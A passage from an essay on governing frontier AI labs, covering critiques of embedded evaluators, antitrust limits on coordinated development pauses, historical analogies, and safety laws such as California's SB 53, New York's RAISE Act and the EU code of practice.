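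Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to letting companies police themselves at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks that Anthropic's proposals all benefit the company and that it can revise them whenever they get in its way. The embedded evaluators also remind him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. If evaluators do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually.

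The comparison with Enron is partly unfair to METR. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of their AI for free. It reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it can probably afford decent salaries. Karpf's worry about jobs is better founded. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a role there and received an offer, which they declined. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

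Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei does want governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, so the two disagree mainly about who should shape the law. Legal power may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks, but had not made it fix the problems in time. METR can ask Anthropic for changes but cannot order them, and Anthropic can end its access.

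### What rivals may agree on

The leading developers might prefer a joint pause to waiting for one another to set an example, but agreeing to one could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn some without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually treat a promise by rivals to limit their output in this second way, and that a joint pause has the same form.

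The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies design it. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because the companies have agreed on nothing. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output. Felstead notes that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that could make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

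A company could argue that safety justified the pause, but it might well lose. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more lenient if the pause was meant to prevent a catastrophic risk to people who never bought the product. The company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

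Competition law allows an unwritten norm of restraint but makes it risky for developers to turn that norm into a firmer commitment to each other. If Google learns that Anthropic has delayed a model and independently decides to delay its own, the two have not made an agreement. This is the loosest form of restraint and the easiest to abandon.

Government support could reduce the antitrust risk of an agreed pause. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their advice on cooperation between competitors, and could specify when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. That would help, but a state attorney general could still sue. A statute requiring developers to stop at a particular threshold would largely remove the risk, because they would be complying with a law rather than an agreement with each other.

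Tobacco companies faced a similar difficulty in 1969, when none of them wanted to stop broadcast advertising alone. They offered to take their advertisements off American television and radio if Congress protected them from competition law. Congress instead banned the advertisements starting in January 1971. The ban saved the companies money and ended most of the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been carrying to balance the advertisements. A compulsory AI pause could likewise suit the leading developers if it froze their positions or kept newcomers out. Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI companies and wants narrow protection for safety measures, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

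### From a custom to a law

The two-term limit for American presidents took more than 150 years to become law. George Washington retired in 1797, partly because he was tired of office, and Thomas Jefferson later treated his example as a principle. When supporters of Ulysses Grant discussed a third term in 1875, the House of Representatives voted by more than ten to one that breaking the custom would be "unwise, unpatriotic, and fraught with peril". But in 1940, with much of Europe at war, Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term and won with about 55 percent of the vote, and he won a fourth in 1944.

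Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947, when Roosevelt was dead and the Republicans, who had lost to him four times, controlled both houses. The states ratified it in 1951. It exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman, so nobody in power had much to lose, and anyone could check compliance by counting elections. AI legislation lacks both advantages, because it would bind powerful companies at once and no simple number expresses how dangerous a model is. Even the amendment is ambiguous. It bars anyone from being "elected" president more than twice, and lawyers disagree about whether a former two-term president could return to office through the vice presidency.

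California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of the companies' safety frameworks enforceable. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

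A company therefore breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but generally not if it openly rewrites the framework first. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it removed its old promise to pause, which the law did not prevent. Even under a statute, a company's obligations to the public can depend on how it words its own framework. In the same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model also had another ability, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

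New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is now quite similar, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with the legislature to remove this prohibition, leaving a law that requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans.

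The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to decide in advance which risks are acceptable and to proceed with a model only if its risks meet that standard. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the act.

| Law | What a company must do | What it can still decide |
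|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents | Where to set its thresholds, and when to change them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Where to set its thresholds, and whether to pause |
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, proceed only if they are acceptable | Which risks count as acceptable, subject to challenge by the European Commission |

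None of these laws sets a common speed for AI development or requires a company to wait for its rivals. The European rules come closest to requiring restraint, because a regulator can tell a company that its assessment was inadequate.

Several proposals would create a federal standard, but Congress has passed none of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI suggested copying the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states. It notes that this plan appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation, and would have the federal law override the states only on the safety matters it covers. In November Amodei also called for embedded evaluators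 at every frontier company and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further than OpenAI's plan by requiring developers to put their most advanced models through a government testing programme before deploying them.

A federal law based on today's frameworks could preserve their weaknesses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. If Congress took three years to revise a test that became outdated in six months, companies could comply with a useless rule for most of that time. If the law also overrode state laws, California could not fix the problem itself. Lawfare has criticised many state AI laws for lacking an expiry date that would force legislators to check whether they worked. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring a state department to recommend updates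 every year, but the legislature can ignore them.

A weak law can also undermine the norm it was meant to support. In an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) introduced a small fine at six of them for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres removed the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and now thought they were paying for the extra time. A developer that expected to earn $100 million from releasing a model a month early could treat California's $1 million penalty the same way, although the bad publicity might still deter it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, which would be much harder to treat as a fee for releasing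 early.
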